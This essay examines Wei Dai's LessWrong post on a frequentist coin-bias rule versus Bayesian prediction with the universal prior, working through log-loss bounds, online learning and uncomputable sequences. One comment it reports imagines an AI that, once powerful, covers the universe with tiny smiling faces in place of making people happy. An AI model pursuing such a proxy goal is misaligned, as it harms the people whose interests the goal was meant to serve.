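# Wei Dai's "Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic" and the limits of Solomonoff induction

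## The coin machine and the frequentist rule

Statisticians have long disagreed about what a probability is, and the disagreement affects how they learn from data. For a Bayesian, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something. The Bayesian must start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible answers before any data, and applies Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, the probabilities after the data. For a frequentist, a probability is a long-run frequency, and a good method gives right answers often enough over many uses. The frequentist can judge a method this way without a prior.

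*Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic*, which Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 April 2010, compares the frequentist and Bayesian approaches using a small puzzle about biased coins. Dai is a computer engineer. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the introduction to an interview, lists cryptography, cryptocurrency systems, decision theory and AI safety among Dai's fields. The post is a late reply to *Bayesian Flame* (2009), in which the pseudonymous LessWrong writer cousin_it set out to start an argument about statistics on a site where most people took the Bayesian side for granted.

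cousin_it's main claim was that a frequentist can estimate 100 unrelated quantities from 100 separate data sets and have 90 of the estimates turn out true, "always 90% in the long run", while a Bayesian's success rate depends on the priors. The standard tool for this is the confidence interval. It is a recipe for turning data into a range, built so that the range has a 90% chance of covering the true value whatever the true value happens to be. Since the 90% holds for each possible value separately, it holds for any mixture of them, and nobody has to say in advance which values are likely.

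To show what can happen without such a guarantee, *Bayesian Flame* quotes a short comic play by the statistician Larry Wasserman. A ruined man named Pennypacker has published thousands of Bayesian 95% intervals, and better measurements have since shown that only 3% of them contained the truth. Van Nostrand, the renowned Bayesian statistician he had consulted, tells him, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage". Coherence means that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, and coverage means that the intervals contain the truth as often as advertised. The play comes from Wasserman's *Frequentist Bayes is Objective* (2006), which argues that Bayesian procedures count as objective when they also have good frequentist properties. The paper doesn't oppose priors as such. In *Bayesian Flame*, cousin_it concedes that hardly anyone thinks you can beat Bayes when you have a clear-cut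 prior, and concludes that neither side has a coherent theory of how to draw conclusions about the world.

### The rule and why it works

Dai agreed that the frequentist feat is possible and looked for the simplest example of it. A machine produces coins of two types. A head-biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and a tail-biased coin lands tails with probability 0.9. You know this, but not how the machine determines the type of each coin. You see one toss of each coin and then have to name its type and give a probability that you are right.

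The frequentist rule is to answer "head-biased, with probability 0.9" after heads and "tail-biased, with probability 0.9" after tails. Anyone who follows it will identify the bias correctly for about 90% of the coins in the long run, however the machine works.

The proof is short. The answer is wrong exactly when a coin lands on the side it is biased against, which has a 0.1 chance for both head-biased and tail-biased coins. The tosses are independent, so by the law of large numbers the share of errors converges to 10% with probability 1. This holds for every sequence of types, because the proof doesn't require predicting or describing them. The machine might make only head-biased coins, follow the digits of pi (one of Dai's examples), or follow an uncomputable sequence, which no computer program can produce.

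The share of right answers is reliably close to 90% only in the long run. Over 100 coins, the number of right answers averages 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so 85 or 94 would be unremarkable. Over 10,000 coins, the share will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of 90%.

The proof also assumes that the 0.9 is correct and that the noise in each toss is independent of how the machine picks the types. If the coins land on their favoured side only 80% of the time, a person following the rule will be right 80% of the time while claiming 90%. The machine may use earlier tosses in any way to pick the next type, since the next coin still has a 0.1 chance of misleading, but its choice can't depend on the noise in the coming toss. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 settles each toss, so that a head-biased coin lands heads if the number is below 0.9 and a tail-biased coin lands heads if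 it is below 0.1. A machine with access to that number could issue a tail-biased coin whenever it is below 0.1 and a head-biased coin whenever it is 0.9 or more. The toss would mislead every time in both cases, and the error rate would double to 20%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had already questioned the first assumption in a comment on *Bayesian Flame*. Frequentists, he wrote, assume perfect information about the experimental setup and the likelihood ratios. In the coin example, that information is the 0.9. He asked where such knowledge comes from and whether Bayesians can get their priors from the same place. cousin_it answered that it comes from the world, which supplies experimental setups but not priors. Dai thought Yudkowsky's criticism was valid but incomplete, because we may often know the setup much better than the process behind the thing we want to estimate. A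 doctor may know a test's error rate from careful trials but have little idea how common the disease is among the doctor's patients. Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't settle whether the doctor should give up on priors.

### What the rule costs

Dai's own criticism is about accuracy. If a machine makes only head-biased coins, about 90% of the tosses come up heads, and after a few hundred tosses most people would start to suspect that all the coins are head-biased. Someone who sticks to the rule never acts on that suspicion. They keep answering "tail-biased, with probability 0.9" for the roughly 10% of coins that land tails, and they are wrong every time.

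Log loss puts a number on this. It is a penalty in bits, equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what turned out true. (Dai uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it the Bayes score.) A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, and one who said 50/50 loses 1 bit. Under the frequentist rule a right answer costs 0.152 bits and a wrong one 3.322 bits, so the average is

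0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per coin.

That is 469 bits over a thousand coins, when a person who knew how this machine works would have lost none.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The follower of the rule is perfectly calibrated when all the answers are pooled, because each came with a probability of 0.9 and 90% of them were right. But when the answers are separated by the bias they name, the "head-biased, 0.9" answers for this machine are right 100% of the time and the "tail-biased, 0.9" answers are right 0% of the time. The frequentist guarantee covers only the pooled figure. Somebody who had to bet on a particular coin after seeing tails would care much more about the separate figures.

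Bayes' rule gives the probability this person needs. A toss of tails is nine times as likely from a tail-biased coin as from a head-biased one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "tail-biased" by nine. If the machine makes 99% head-biased coins, in no particular order, the odds of a tail-biased coin start at 1 to 99. After a toss of tails they are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, about 0.083. The frequentist rule gives 0.9. The table shows the correct probabilities for several such machines, along with the average log loss of a forecaster who knows and uses the share of head-biased coins.

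| Share of head-biased coins | Probability of tail-biased after tails | Probability of head-biased after heads | Log loss of informed forecaster | Log loss of frequentist rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 70% | 0.794 | 0.955 | 0.425 | 0.469 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.258 | 0.469 |
| 99% | 0.083 | 0.999 | 0.056 | 0.469 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 |

If 90% of the coins are head-biased, a coin that lands tails is equally likely to be head-biased or tail-biased. In his comment, Yudkowsky recommended that the frequentist report only the likelihood ratio, here a factor of nine, and let each reader combine it with a prior to get a posterior.

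### The matching prior

The top row of the table shows the one share at which the frequentist's numbers are correct for each kind of answer. To find it directly, let p be the prior probability that a coin is head-biased, and require that a toss of heads lead to 0.9:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 0.9.

Multiplying out gives 0.09p = 0.09(1 − p), so p = 1/2. The coins must also be independent under the prior, or earlier tosses would change the answer for later ones. Under these two conditions, the Bayesian gives the same answers as the frequentist on every coin. Statisticians call a prior with this property a matching prior. Dai instead derives it as the maximum entropy prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the stated facts allow.

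This prior rules out learning from past tosses, though it looks like a modest admission of ignorance. A Bayesian who holds it is certain that the first 999 coins carry no information about the thousandth. If 900 of 1,000 tosses come up heads, which is extremely improbable under this prior, the Bayesian still expects the next toss to be 50/50.

Some readers concluded that the frequentist had been using a prior all along. One commenter on *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* argued that ruling out every bias except 0.9 and 0.1 is a tremendous prior assumption, and that declining to give the shares of the two types only makes the prior incomplete. Another replied that nothing was missing, because the rule is exactly equivalent to assuming an even split. The two approaches do give identical answers, but the Bayesian with that prior believes that half the coins are head-biased, and can be badly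 wrong about that, while the frequentist's 90% holds whatever the shares are.

It is easy to choose a prior that lets a Bayesian learn from earlier tosses. A third commenter would have treated the share of head-biased coins as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under that prior, a single toss of heads raises the probability that the next coin is head-biased from 0.5 to 0.633. If the next coin then shows tails, the probability that it is tail-biased is 0.84 instead of 0.9. After thousands of tosses from the all-heads machine, this Bayesian would have nearly stopped answering "tail-biased". However, someone pointed out in reply that a Bayesian with this prior can't distinguish a machine that strictly alternates between the two types from one that picks them at random.

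### The minimax defence

The best argument for the frequentist rule in the comments treats the puzzle as a game against an opponent. The commenter argued that the rule gets you your 90% however malicious the universe is, whereas other strategies take risks in the hope that the opponent is stupid. The commenter compared the rule to a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, and credited the formal connection to the statistician Abraham Wald.

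The claim is easy to prove for this puzzle. The rule's average loss is 0.469 bits per coin against every machine, so its worst case is also 0.469. If a machine picks each type by a fair coin flip, the best possible answers are 0.9 and 0.9, and their average loss is 0.469 bits. Every strategy therefore has a worst case of at least 0.469 bits, which the frequentist rule achieves.

Departing from the cautious rule also carries a risk. A forecaster who relies on the figures for a 99% head-biased machine has an average loss of 0.056 bits. If the machine switches to making only tail-biased coins, the loss rises to about 4.2 bits per coin until the forecaster notices, roughly nine times the loss under the cautious rule.

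Two replies in the thread weaken this argument. If one should expect malice, a Bayesian can put it in the prior. It also isn't clear that a frequentist has to play so cautiously. Dai wrote that the frequentist "isn't supposed to" notice the run of heads, and a commenter asked what compels a frequentist to use that rule, unless they had committed to it at the start. Mathematically, nothing does. If a share h of the coins is head-biased, the tosses come up heads with frequency 0.1 + 0.8h, so anyone can estimate h by counting heads, and estimating frequencies is ordinary frequentist practice. The label is also broad. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, another LessWrong essay, applies it to everything non-Bayesian, including statistical learning theory. Dai's example counts against a frequentist who wants only the 90% guarantee, but it is weaker as a case against frequentism in general.

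Dai's preferred alternative was a Bayesian with the universal prior, which favours sequences of types that short computer programs can generate. Dai wrote that in the long run this Bayesian scores almost as well as someone who knows exactly how the machine works, provided the machine involves no uncomputable physics. Dai called this magic as well, and admitted not really understanding why it works. Dai left open whether the universal prior is our actual prior or only a handy substitute for it, why our universe looks like a giant computer, and what follows if its physics isn't computable. Dai chose the universal prior anyway, because if both methods are magic one might as well "pick the stronger one". The commenter who had offered the minimax defence was not persuaded, and still didn't know what "stronger" was supposed to mean.

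## What the universal prior guarantees

Dai called the universal prior "stronger" because of its log loss over a long run of coins. Whether that is right depends on how the prior assigns its probabilities and on a detail of the game that Dai didn't specify.

### Random programs

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can run. *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* defines the universal prior with an example in which each coin is biased toward heads, written as 1, or tails, written as 0. The prior probability that the first four coins are biased toward heads, heads, tails and tails is the probability that a universal Turing machine outputs 1100 as its first four bits when its input is a string of random bits. The same method gives a probability M(x) for every string x.

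Random input amounts to a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 20 bits turns up at the start of the input with probability 2^(−20), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(Each program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that nothing enters the sum twice.)

One commenter asked Dai why the random bits have to pass through a machine. Without the machine, every string of n bits would have probability 2^(−n), which is the matching prior again. The universal machine makes long regular strings more probable because short programs can print them. If a 20-bit program prints 1 forever, M gives a run of a thousand 1s a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, while fair coin tosses would give it 2^(−1000). Most irregular strings of a thousand bits have no program much shorter than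 themselves, so their probabilities stay tiny. After a thousand 1s, programs that keep printing 1 account for nearly all the remaining probability.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If a machine's output is partly random, the machine's K is the length of the shortest program that computes its output probabilities. K depends on which universal machine one uses, but switching to another changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. Because some programs run forever without printing another bit, M's probabilities for the next 0 and the next 1 can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure, and the arguments below don't depend on this shortfall.

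### Two bounds from one inequality

M has a second description, which makes its guarantees easy to prove. As the computer scientist Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains, M is the same, up to a constant factor, as a weighted average of all computable probability distributions (and some semimeasures besides), in which a distribution ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). None of the terms in the average is negative. The whole is therefore at least as large as any one of them:

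M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), up to a constant factor, for every string x.

This property is called dominance. To turn it into a statement about log loss, note that a forecaster who predicts a string one bit at a time gives the whole string a probability equal to the product of the separate forecasts. The total log loss is then minus the base-2 logarithm of that product. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

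total loss of M ≤ total loss of ν + K(ν) + a constant.

This derivation assumes nothing about where the string came from, so the bound holds whether a program produced it or an opponent chose it to fool M. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the same thing in one line for any weighted pool of forecasters. On every sequence, the weighted average loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a forecaster whose weight is w. A forecaster who says 50/50 before each coin's type is revealed loses exactly 1 bit per coin and needs only a very short program, so M can never lose much more than n bits on n coins.

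Dai's guarantee is the special case in which ν is the machine itself. If the machine is computable, M's expected total loss is at most about K(machine) bits more than that of someone who knows the machine. This bound is larger for more complicated machines, but it is finite even though the number of coins is infinite. Hutter also shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on this by more than a constant.

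The two ideas combine in an inequality that holds for every machine μ, computable or not:

D_n(μ‖M) ≤ D_n(μ‖ξ) + K(ξ) ln 2, up to an additive constant.

Here D_n(μ‖ξ) is the expected extra loss of a forecaster ξ over the first n observations, compared with someone who knows μ. It is in natural-logarithm units, so the ln 2 converts K from bits. ξ has to be computable, but μ doesn't.

If a machine makes each coin head-biased with a fixed probability h, one way to predict the coins is to treat all values of h as equally likely, as one commenter did. This method is computable, and for h strictly between 0 and 1 its extra loss after n coins grows like half of log₂ n, which is about 5 bits at a thousand coins and 10 at a million. By Hutter's inequality, M does worse than this method by at most a constant, even if no program can compute h. If h is computable, M's extra loss stays below a fixed limit,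 while the commenter's keeps growing.

### Twenty bits against 0.469 per coin

Dai's post never says whether the player finds out the true type of each coin. Suppose first that the player does, immediately after answering.

The bounds above left out the toss that the player sees before answering, but for a computable machine the bound on the type still holds. M's expected extra loss on the toss and type together is its expected extra loss on the toss plus its expected extra loss on the type given the toss. Neither term can be negative, so the expected extra loss on the type is still at most about K(machine).

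If the machine makes only head-biased coins, and "always head-biased" is the 20-bit program from before, M loses at most about 20 bits in total, however many coins there are. The frequentist rule loses 0.469 bits per coin, so its total loss passes 20 bits after 43 coins.

The advantage takes longer to appear when there is less to learn. If 70% of the machine's coins are head-biased and they come in random order, someone who knows this loses 0.425 bits per coin, only 0.044 fewer than the frequentist. Even if the program for this machine also took 20 bits, M could need more than 450 coins to make up for them. It eventually does, and its lead then keeps growing, which is what Dai meant by beating the frequentist "by an unbounded margin".

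Dai made an exception for a machine that settles into choosing each type independently with probability 1/2. The frequentist's answers can't be improved for such choices, and M may end up a few bits behind. A machine that settles this way could also start out predictable and drift towards 50/50 so quickly that the total available gain is finite. M's advantage would then be finite too, and might not make up for what M loses while learning the machine.

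### If the types stay hidden

In the more natural reading of Dai's game, the player sees only the tosses and never learns the types. Dai claimed that M does as well as someone who knows the machine "except by a constant", but a short calculation shows that this claim can fail here.

Suppose again that the true machine is "always head-biased". M contains many rival hypotheses, including "head-biased with probability 1 − 2^(−k)" for each whole number k. A toss lands heads with probability 0.9 under the true hypothesis and 0.9 − 0.8 × 2^(−k) under the rival. The evidence one toss provides against the rival is proportional to the square of the difference between these probabilities, and is about 5 × 4^(−k) bits. Gathering one bit of evidence therefore takes about 4^k/5 coins, and until then the rival keeps roughly its initial weight.

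Meanwhile the rival makes M's predictions slightly less certain for every coin. If w is the rival's weight relative to the truth, M assigns a probability of about w × 2^(−k) to "tail-biased", averaged over the tosses, for a loss of about 1.44 × w × 2^(−k) bits per coin. Over 4^k/5 coins, the total loss is about 0.29 × w × 2^k bits. The table uses w = 2^(−10), as if the rival's program were 10 bits longer than the true one.

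| k | Coins before one bit of evidence | Loss per coin from this rival (bits) | Total loss by then (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210,000 | 1.4 × 10^(−6) | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^(−9) | 295 |
| 30 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^(−12) | 300,000 |

All three rows describe the same true machine, because M contains the rivals for every k at once. The weight w shrinks as k grows, but only about as fast as k becomes harder to describe, which is roughly like 1/k with some logarithmic factors. The factor 2^k doubles at every step, much faster than w shrinks, so no constant bounds the total.

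When the types are revealed, the same rival causes almost no loss. It predicts a tail-biased coin about once in every 2^k coins, so its weight starts to fall after about 2^k coins instead of 4^k. The total loss before then is about w × 2^(−k) × 2^k = w.

Dai's claim also holds if the player has to forecast the tosses rather than the types. A small error in a probability near 0.9 produces a loss proportional to the square of the error, whereas the same error about something certain produces a loss proportional to the error itself. The tosses provide evidence against the rival at the same quadratic rate at which it adds to the loss, so the total loss stays bounded.

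This failure matters less than the last column suggests, because by the time M has lost 295 bits to the k = 20 rival, the frequentist rule has lost about 10^11 bits. M's total loss in this example grows roughly like the square root of the number of coins, so its loss per coin goes to zero and its lead over the frequentist rule still grows without limit. On this reading, Dai correctly identified the better method, though he was wrong about the constant.

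### How large the constant can be

A different objection accepts the constant and asks about its size. One of Dai's commenters pointed out that the constants "could be terrible", and that a method whose first Graham's number of guesses are bad is useless for almost any purpose. (Graham's number is a famous integer far too large to write out in ordinary notation.)

For a coin machine that follows a fixed pattern, with the types revealed, the bound directly limits the number of bad guesses. M loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the true type a probability of 1/2 or less before the toss, so this can happen at most about K(machine) times. A Graham's number of bad guesses would require either an absurdly complicated coin machine or an absurd choice of universal machine. The second is possible because the definition of M allows a universal machine on which "always head-biased" takes a billion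 bits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, states the bound as the length of the program that simulates the competing forecaster, and notes that a poor enough universal machine can make this length arbitrarily large.

Hutter relies on natural universal machines having constants of reasonable size. He counts 100 as reasonable and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. This standard is generous, because if M lost 2^30 bits, the frequentist rule would stay ahead for more than two billion coins. Hutter concedes that M's predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and recommends first giving it all our scientific knowledge, so that it starts with a long string. The guarantee then depends on the length of the shortest program for the machine given that knowledge. This is sensible advice, but it means that the guarantee for the first few dozen coins rests on the background knowledge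 and hardly at all on M.

The bound can also be far higher than the actual number of errors. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture that takes about a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors. But after one copy of the picture, the shortest program for the rest is very short, since it only has to repeat that copy, and a separate bound on future errors shows that few errors remain.

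Neither bound tightly constrains M's prediction for any particular coin. If every coin so far has been head-biased, the probability M gives to a tail-biased coin at position n is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. This probability is larger when n is easy to describe. M therefore gives a tail-biased coin a higher probability at position 1,048,576, which is 2^20, than at a typical position nearby. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and points to the software problems people expected on 1 January 2000. Large jumps must be rare, because the probabilities have a finite sum over all n.

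### A frequentist version

The bound that holds on every sequence doesn't look especially Bayesian, because it is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't require anyone to believe the prior. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, uses this point in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* to answer people who say they are Bayesians because they want Solomonoff induction (prediction with M).

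Steinhardt's tool is online learning. A learner makes predictions one at a time and receives a penalty after each. It tries to keep its regret low, where regret is its total penalty minus that of the best adviser in some pool. Steinhardt's example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but can see what other people bet. A standard method gives every adviser a weight, lowers the weights of those who do badly, and bets accordingly. If penalties lie between 0 and 1, the method's average regret after T races with N advisers is at most √(ln N / (2T)), however the races depend on each other. With a billion advisers, that is about 0.10 after a thousand races and 0.01 after a hundred thousand.

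The pool can also contain all Turing machines, if the method gives less weight to machines with longer descriptions. The learner then does nearly as well as any given program, once it has enough data for a program of that length. Steinhardt points out that the data need not be independent or even computable, that the guarantee involves no probability, and that it holds for many measures of error. With log loss, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

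For the penalty Dai used, the frequentist and Bayesian versions give the same forecasts. Steinhardt showed that a frequentist can also claim M's guarantee, which weakens it as a reason to become a Bayesian. For other penalties, the two approaches differ. The online-learning bound holds on every sequence, but the total regret it allows grows like the square root of T. Hutter's bound for these penalties holds on average and requires the machine to be computable. With a 20-bit machine, if someone who knows the machine names 10,000 types wrongly on average, a player who uses M will average at most about 11,080 wrong, ignoring constants.

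Online learning still requires assumptions, because somebody has to choose the pool. If the pool gave equal weight to every possible sequence of T outcomes, N would be 2^T and the bound would stay at 0.59 however long the learner played, which is worse than guessing at random. Favouring short programs avoids this, and a Bayesian makes the same choice by adopting M. The guarantee is also relative to the pool, so a learner with low regret does badly whenever every program in the pool does badly, whereas the frequentist rule is right about 90% of the coins whatever happens.

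In the comments, Yudkowsky doubted that a guarantee based on past performance could handle sudden changes. He imagined an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became powerful enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Steinhardt replied that Bayesians have the same problem. For every program that fits the past, there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically up to the present decision and then attaches an enormous penalty to it. A Bayesian gives the second program a low prior probability, but Steinhardt thought this ignored the problem without solving it.

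## When no program can describe the machine

Dai's guarantee for the universal prior leaves out machines that involve uncomputable physics. No hypothesis in M's mixture matches any of these machines exactly, but M can still succeed on some of them. Hutter's inequality covers an uncomputable machine if some computable forecaster predicts it well, and M can succeed in other cases too. For now, suppose that the player forecasts each coin's type without seeing a toss and learns the type right afterwards. The tosses cause a separate problem, discussed later.

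### Coins that follow the halting problem

All computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose coin n is head-biased if program n eventually stops, and tail-biased if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops, so no program can print the sequence of biases.

The first n types nevertheless have a very short description, consisting of n and the number k of programs among the first n that stop. Anyone who has both numbers can run all n programs side by side until k of them have stopped, and the rest never will. Each number takes about log₂ n bits, so the description takes about 2 log₂ n bits, or roughly 40 for a million programs, plus a constant and a few bits to mark where the first number ends.

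M gives any string with an L-bit description a probability of at least about 2^(−L), so its total loss on the first million coins is at most about 40 bits plus those smaller terms. This works without anyone knowing k, because M's mixture contains a program for every possible k. If k is too small, the program stops waiting too early and mislabels some coin, and M drops it when that coin's type is revealed. If k is too large, the program waits forever and prints nothing. With so small a total loss, M can give the true type a probability of 1/2 or less only a few dozen times in a million coins. Adding the tosses changes little, since the same two numbers and the known 0.9 fully describe the first n coins. The frequentist rule would lose about 469,000 bits on them.

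The short description goes back to Barzdiņš's *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong…* (1968). A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members. The halting programs are one such set, because a program can run all programs in parallel and list each one that halts. Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* states Barzdiņš's result, now known as Barzdins' lemma. For any recursively enumerable set, describing which of the first n numbers belong to it takes at most log₂ n bits plus a constant if n is known, and at most 2 log₂ n plus a constant if it isn't. Kummer also proves that some of these sets need at least 2 log₂ n bits, less a constant, for infinitely many n.

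M can improve on that figure, because M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, including programs that print more answers than necessary. Rounding n up from a million to 2^20 lets the description give just the exponent, 20, in about 5 bits instead of spelling out n in 20 bits. This lowers the bound from 40 bits to about 25, not counting the same overheads.

M's total loss still grows without limit, since it can stay bounded only on a computable sequence. The probability that M assigns to the first n types therefore tends to zero. M's forecasts can still be excellent if that probability shrinks slowly, so its falling to zero doesn't prove that M can't learn the sequence, as people sometimes think. M assigns the first million types a probability of around 2^(−40) or more, while fair coin tosses would produce them with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

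A forecaster that a computer could run may not do as well as M. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) combines Barzdins' lemma with a companion result about running time. For some enumerable sets, the first n answers have a description of about log₂ n bits, but any description that a computer can unpack within a computable time limit is at least a fixed fraction of n bits long. Good computable forecasts would provide a shorter description that could be unpacked within such a limit. Every computable forecaster therefore loses some fixed fraction of a bit per coin on a machine that follows such a set, and M does well only because it is uncomputable.

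### Coins that follow Omega

Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program consists of random bits, provided the machine recognises where its program ends. Let the binary digits of Omega decide the types, with 1 for head-biased and 0 for tail-biased.

The first n digits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts. Once the total reaches the number given by the first n digits, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would push the total above Omega. Twenty digits therefore settle about two million entries of the halting sequence, one for each program of up to twenty bits. Omega's digits are essentially incompressible, since every program that prints the first n of them is at least n bits long, less a constant.

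No computable forecaster can beat chance on such a sequence by more than a constant. Suppose one gets d bits ahead of chance, which means that it gives some beginning x, of length n, a probability of 2^d × 2^(−n). None of the strings on which the forecaster first reaches this lead extends another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The Shannon–Fano code, described in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), turns a probability w into a codeword of at most −log₂ w + 2 bits, so each of these strings has a codeword of at most n − d + 2 bits. Decoding it also requires the forecaster's program and d, but d takes only about log₂ d bits, plus smaller terms. A large lead would therefore compress the start of Omega, which is impossible.

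The same limit applies to M. Since M also does at most a constant worse than chance on every sequence, its total loss on the first n digits is within a constant of n bits. Someone with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program stops, could compute the digits and lose nothing. Dai's comparison with a person who knows the machine fails completely here, though no computable forecaster beats M by more than a constant.

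### A machine that plays against the forecaster

The commenter who offered the minimax defence on *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* called the universal prior "science fiction" and argued that, for any computable prior, one can build a coin machine that computes the Bayesian's expectations and produces flips that violate them. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and showed that no method can meet both requirements.

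The proof constructs the machine. Before each coin, the machine runs the forecaster's program on the types so far and makes a coin of whichever type gets a probability of 1/2 or less. The forecaster therefore loses at least 1 bit on every coin. Yet the sequence is computable, because the machine only has to run the forecaster's program to choose each type, so a person who knows how the machine works loses nothing. M also learns this sequence, with a total loss of at most about the length of the forecaster's program plus a constant.

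A machine could play the same trick on M, but it would have to be uncomputable, since otherwise M would learn it. M would then give each true type a probability of at most 1/2 and lose at least 1 bit each time. Because M dominates the fair coin, its total loss over n forecasts is at most n bits plus a constant c. The excesses over 1 bit therefore add up to at most c, so they must shrink to zero, and M's forecasts must approach 1/2. If c were 20, M could give the true type a probability of 1/4 or less at most 20 times, however long the game went on.

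The worst a malicious machine can do here is drive M back to guessing at chance. It can't make M confidently wrong forever. A computable prior has the same protection if its mixture includes the fair coin, but it is more vulnerable, because even a computable machine can keep it guessing at chance.

### When only part of the sequence is regular

In the examples so far, M learned the pattern whenever there was a computable one. But M can fail to become confident in a pattern that only part of the sequence follows. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits may be anything. They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits, but they prove that for some choices of the odd bits, the probability M gives to the correct even bit keeps dropping well below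 1.

The cause is the shortfall in M's probabilities, which comes from programs that stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues look for strings that get almost all their probability from such programs. They start from an empty string, pick a tiny threshold 2^(−m), and run a computation that approximates M from below. Whenever one continuation of the string has a probability above the threshold, they extend the string with the other bit. Each step uses up at least 2^(−m) of probability, so the process ends, leaving neither continuation above the threshold. But m determines the whole string, so the string is easy to describe and M gives it a probability far above 2^(−m). Almost all of this probability belongs to programs that print nothing further. To produce the sequence, they join such strings for larger and larger m and write every bit twice.

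M assigns the missing probability to neither bit. Solomonoff proposed a normalised version of M, which rescales the probabilities of the next 0 and the next 1 so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues show that this version does learn the even bits. More generally, it learns any computable rule that either predicts the next bit correctly or makes no prediction, however irregular the remaining bits are. They were surprised that normalisation mattered, because almost every earlier result about M had held with or without it.

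Their proof relied on an unpublished theorem, cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of it and supplied their own proof, which also shows how fast the normalised M learns. They suspect that plain M's failure on repeated bits depends on which version of M one picks. The error is the probability given to the wrong bit. For a computable rule, the sum of the squared errors stays bounded, but the sum of the errors may not. For example, if the errors are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their squares add up to about 1.64, while the errors add up to infinity. When errors are small, log loss follows the sum of the errors, not the sum of their squares. M can therefore lose an unlimited number of bits on the regular part of a sequence, although this loss grows very slowly, at most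 a little faster than the square of the logarithm of the length.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov get a better bound when the rule is a classifier, which takes an input and labels it. For example, a classifier that distinguishes black-and-white films from colour ones is simple, but a probability distribution over realistic films would be very complex. Solomonoff's usual bound is of little use here because it includes the complexity of both. Their bound on the squared errors includes only the complexity of the classifier. If the classifier's program runs within a computable time limit, this bound grows like a power of the program's length, whereas their bound for general rules grows exponentially. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even when the correct label is always 0.

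### The 0.9 as a partial model

Dai's player is in a similar position. The known 0.9 is a partial model, a hypothesis that fixes some features of a process (the tosses) and leaves the rest open (the choice of types). Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls it an incomplete model and credits the formal version to Kosoy, who represents such a model as a set of probability distributions. The frequentist rule's guarantee depends only on the 0.9. A Bayesian who uses M has to combine the 0.9 with hypotheses about the types, which may all be wrong.

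One of Dai's commenters claimed that M's score can differ from the frequentist's by at most a constant, even in a malicious universe. When M forecasts the types without tosses, it can't fall more than a constant behind chance, because it dominates the fair coin. But in Dai's game the player sees a toss, then answers, and is scored only on the answer. The usual proof has a gap in that case.

The Bayesian who holds the matching prior gives each toss a probability of 1/2 and so loses 1 bit on it, then loses an average of 0.469 bits on the coin's type, for a total of 1.469 bits per coin. Dominance keeps M's average total loss over n coins below 1.469n bits plus a constant, but it doesn't control how that loss divides between tosses and types. If M lost only 0.9 bits on each toss, it could lose 0.569 bits on each type and stay within the bound. That is 0.1 bits more per type than the frequentist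 loses, and M would score worse under Dai's scoring because it includes only the losses on types.

This doesn't prove that M ever loses to the frequentist by more than a constant. Forecasting tosses well usually means forecasting types well, which should improve the answers too. For a computable machine, the gap closes because the machine is in M's mixture. For the halting machine, a short computable hypothesis matches the first n coins exactly. The uncertainty is about machines such as those that follow Omega or are designed to defeat M's forecasts, since nothing in the mixture fits them.

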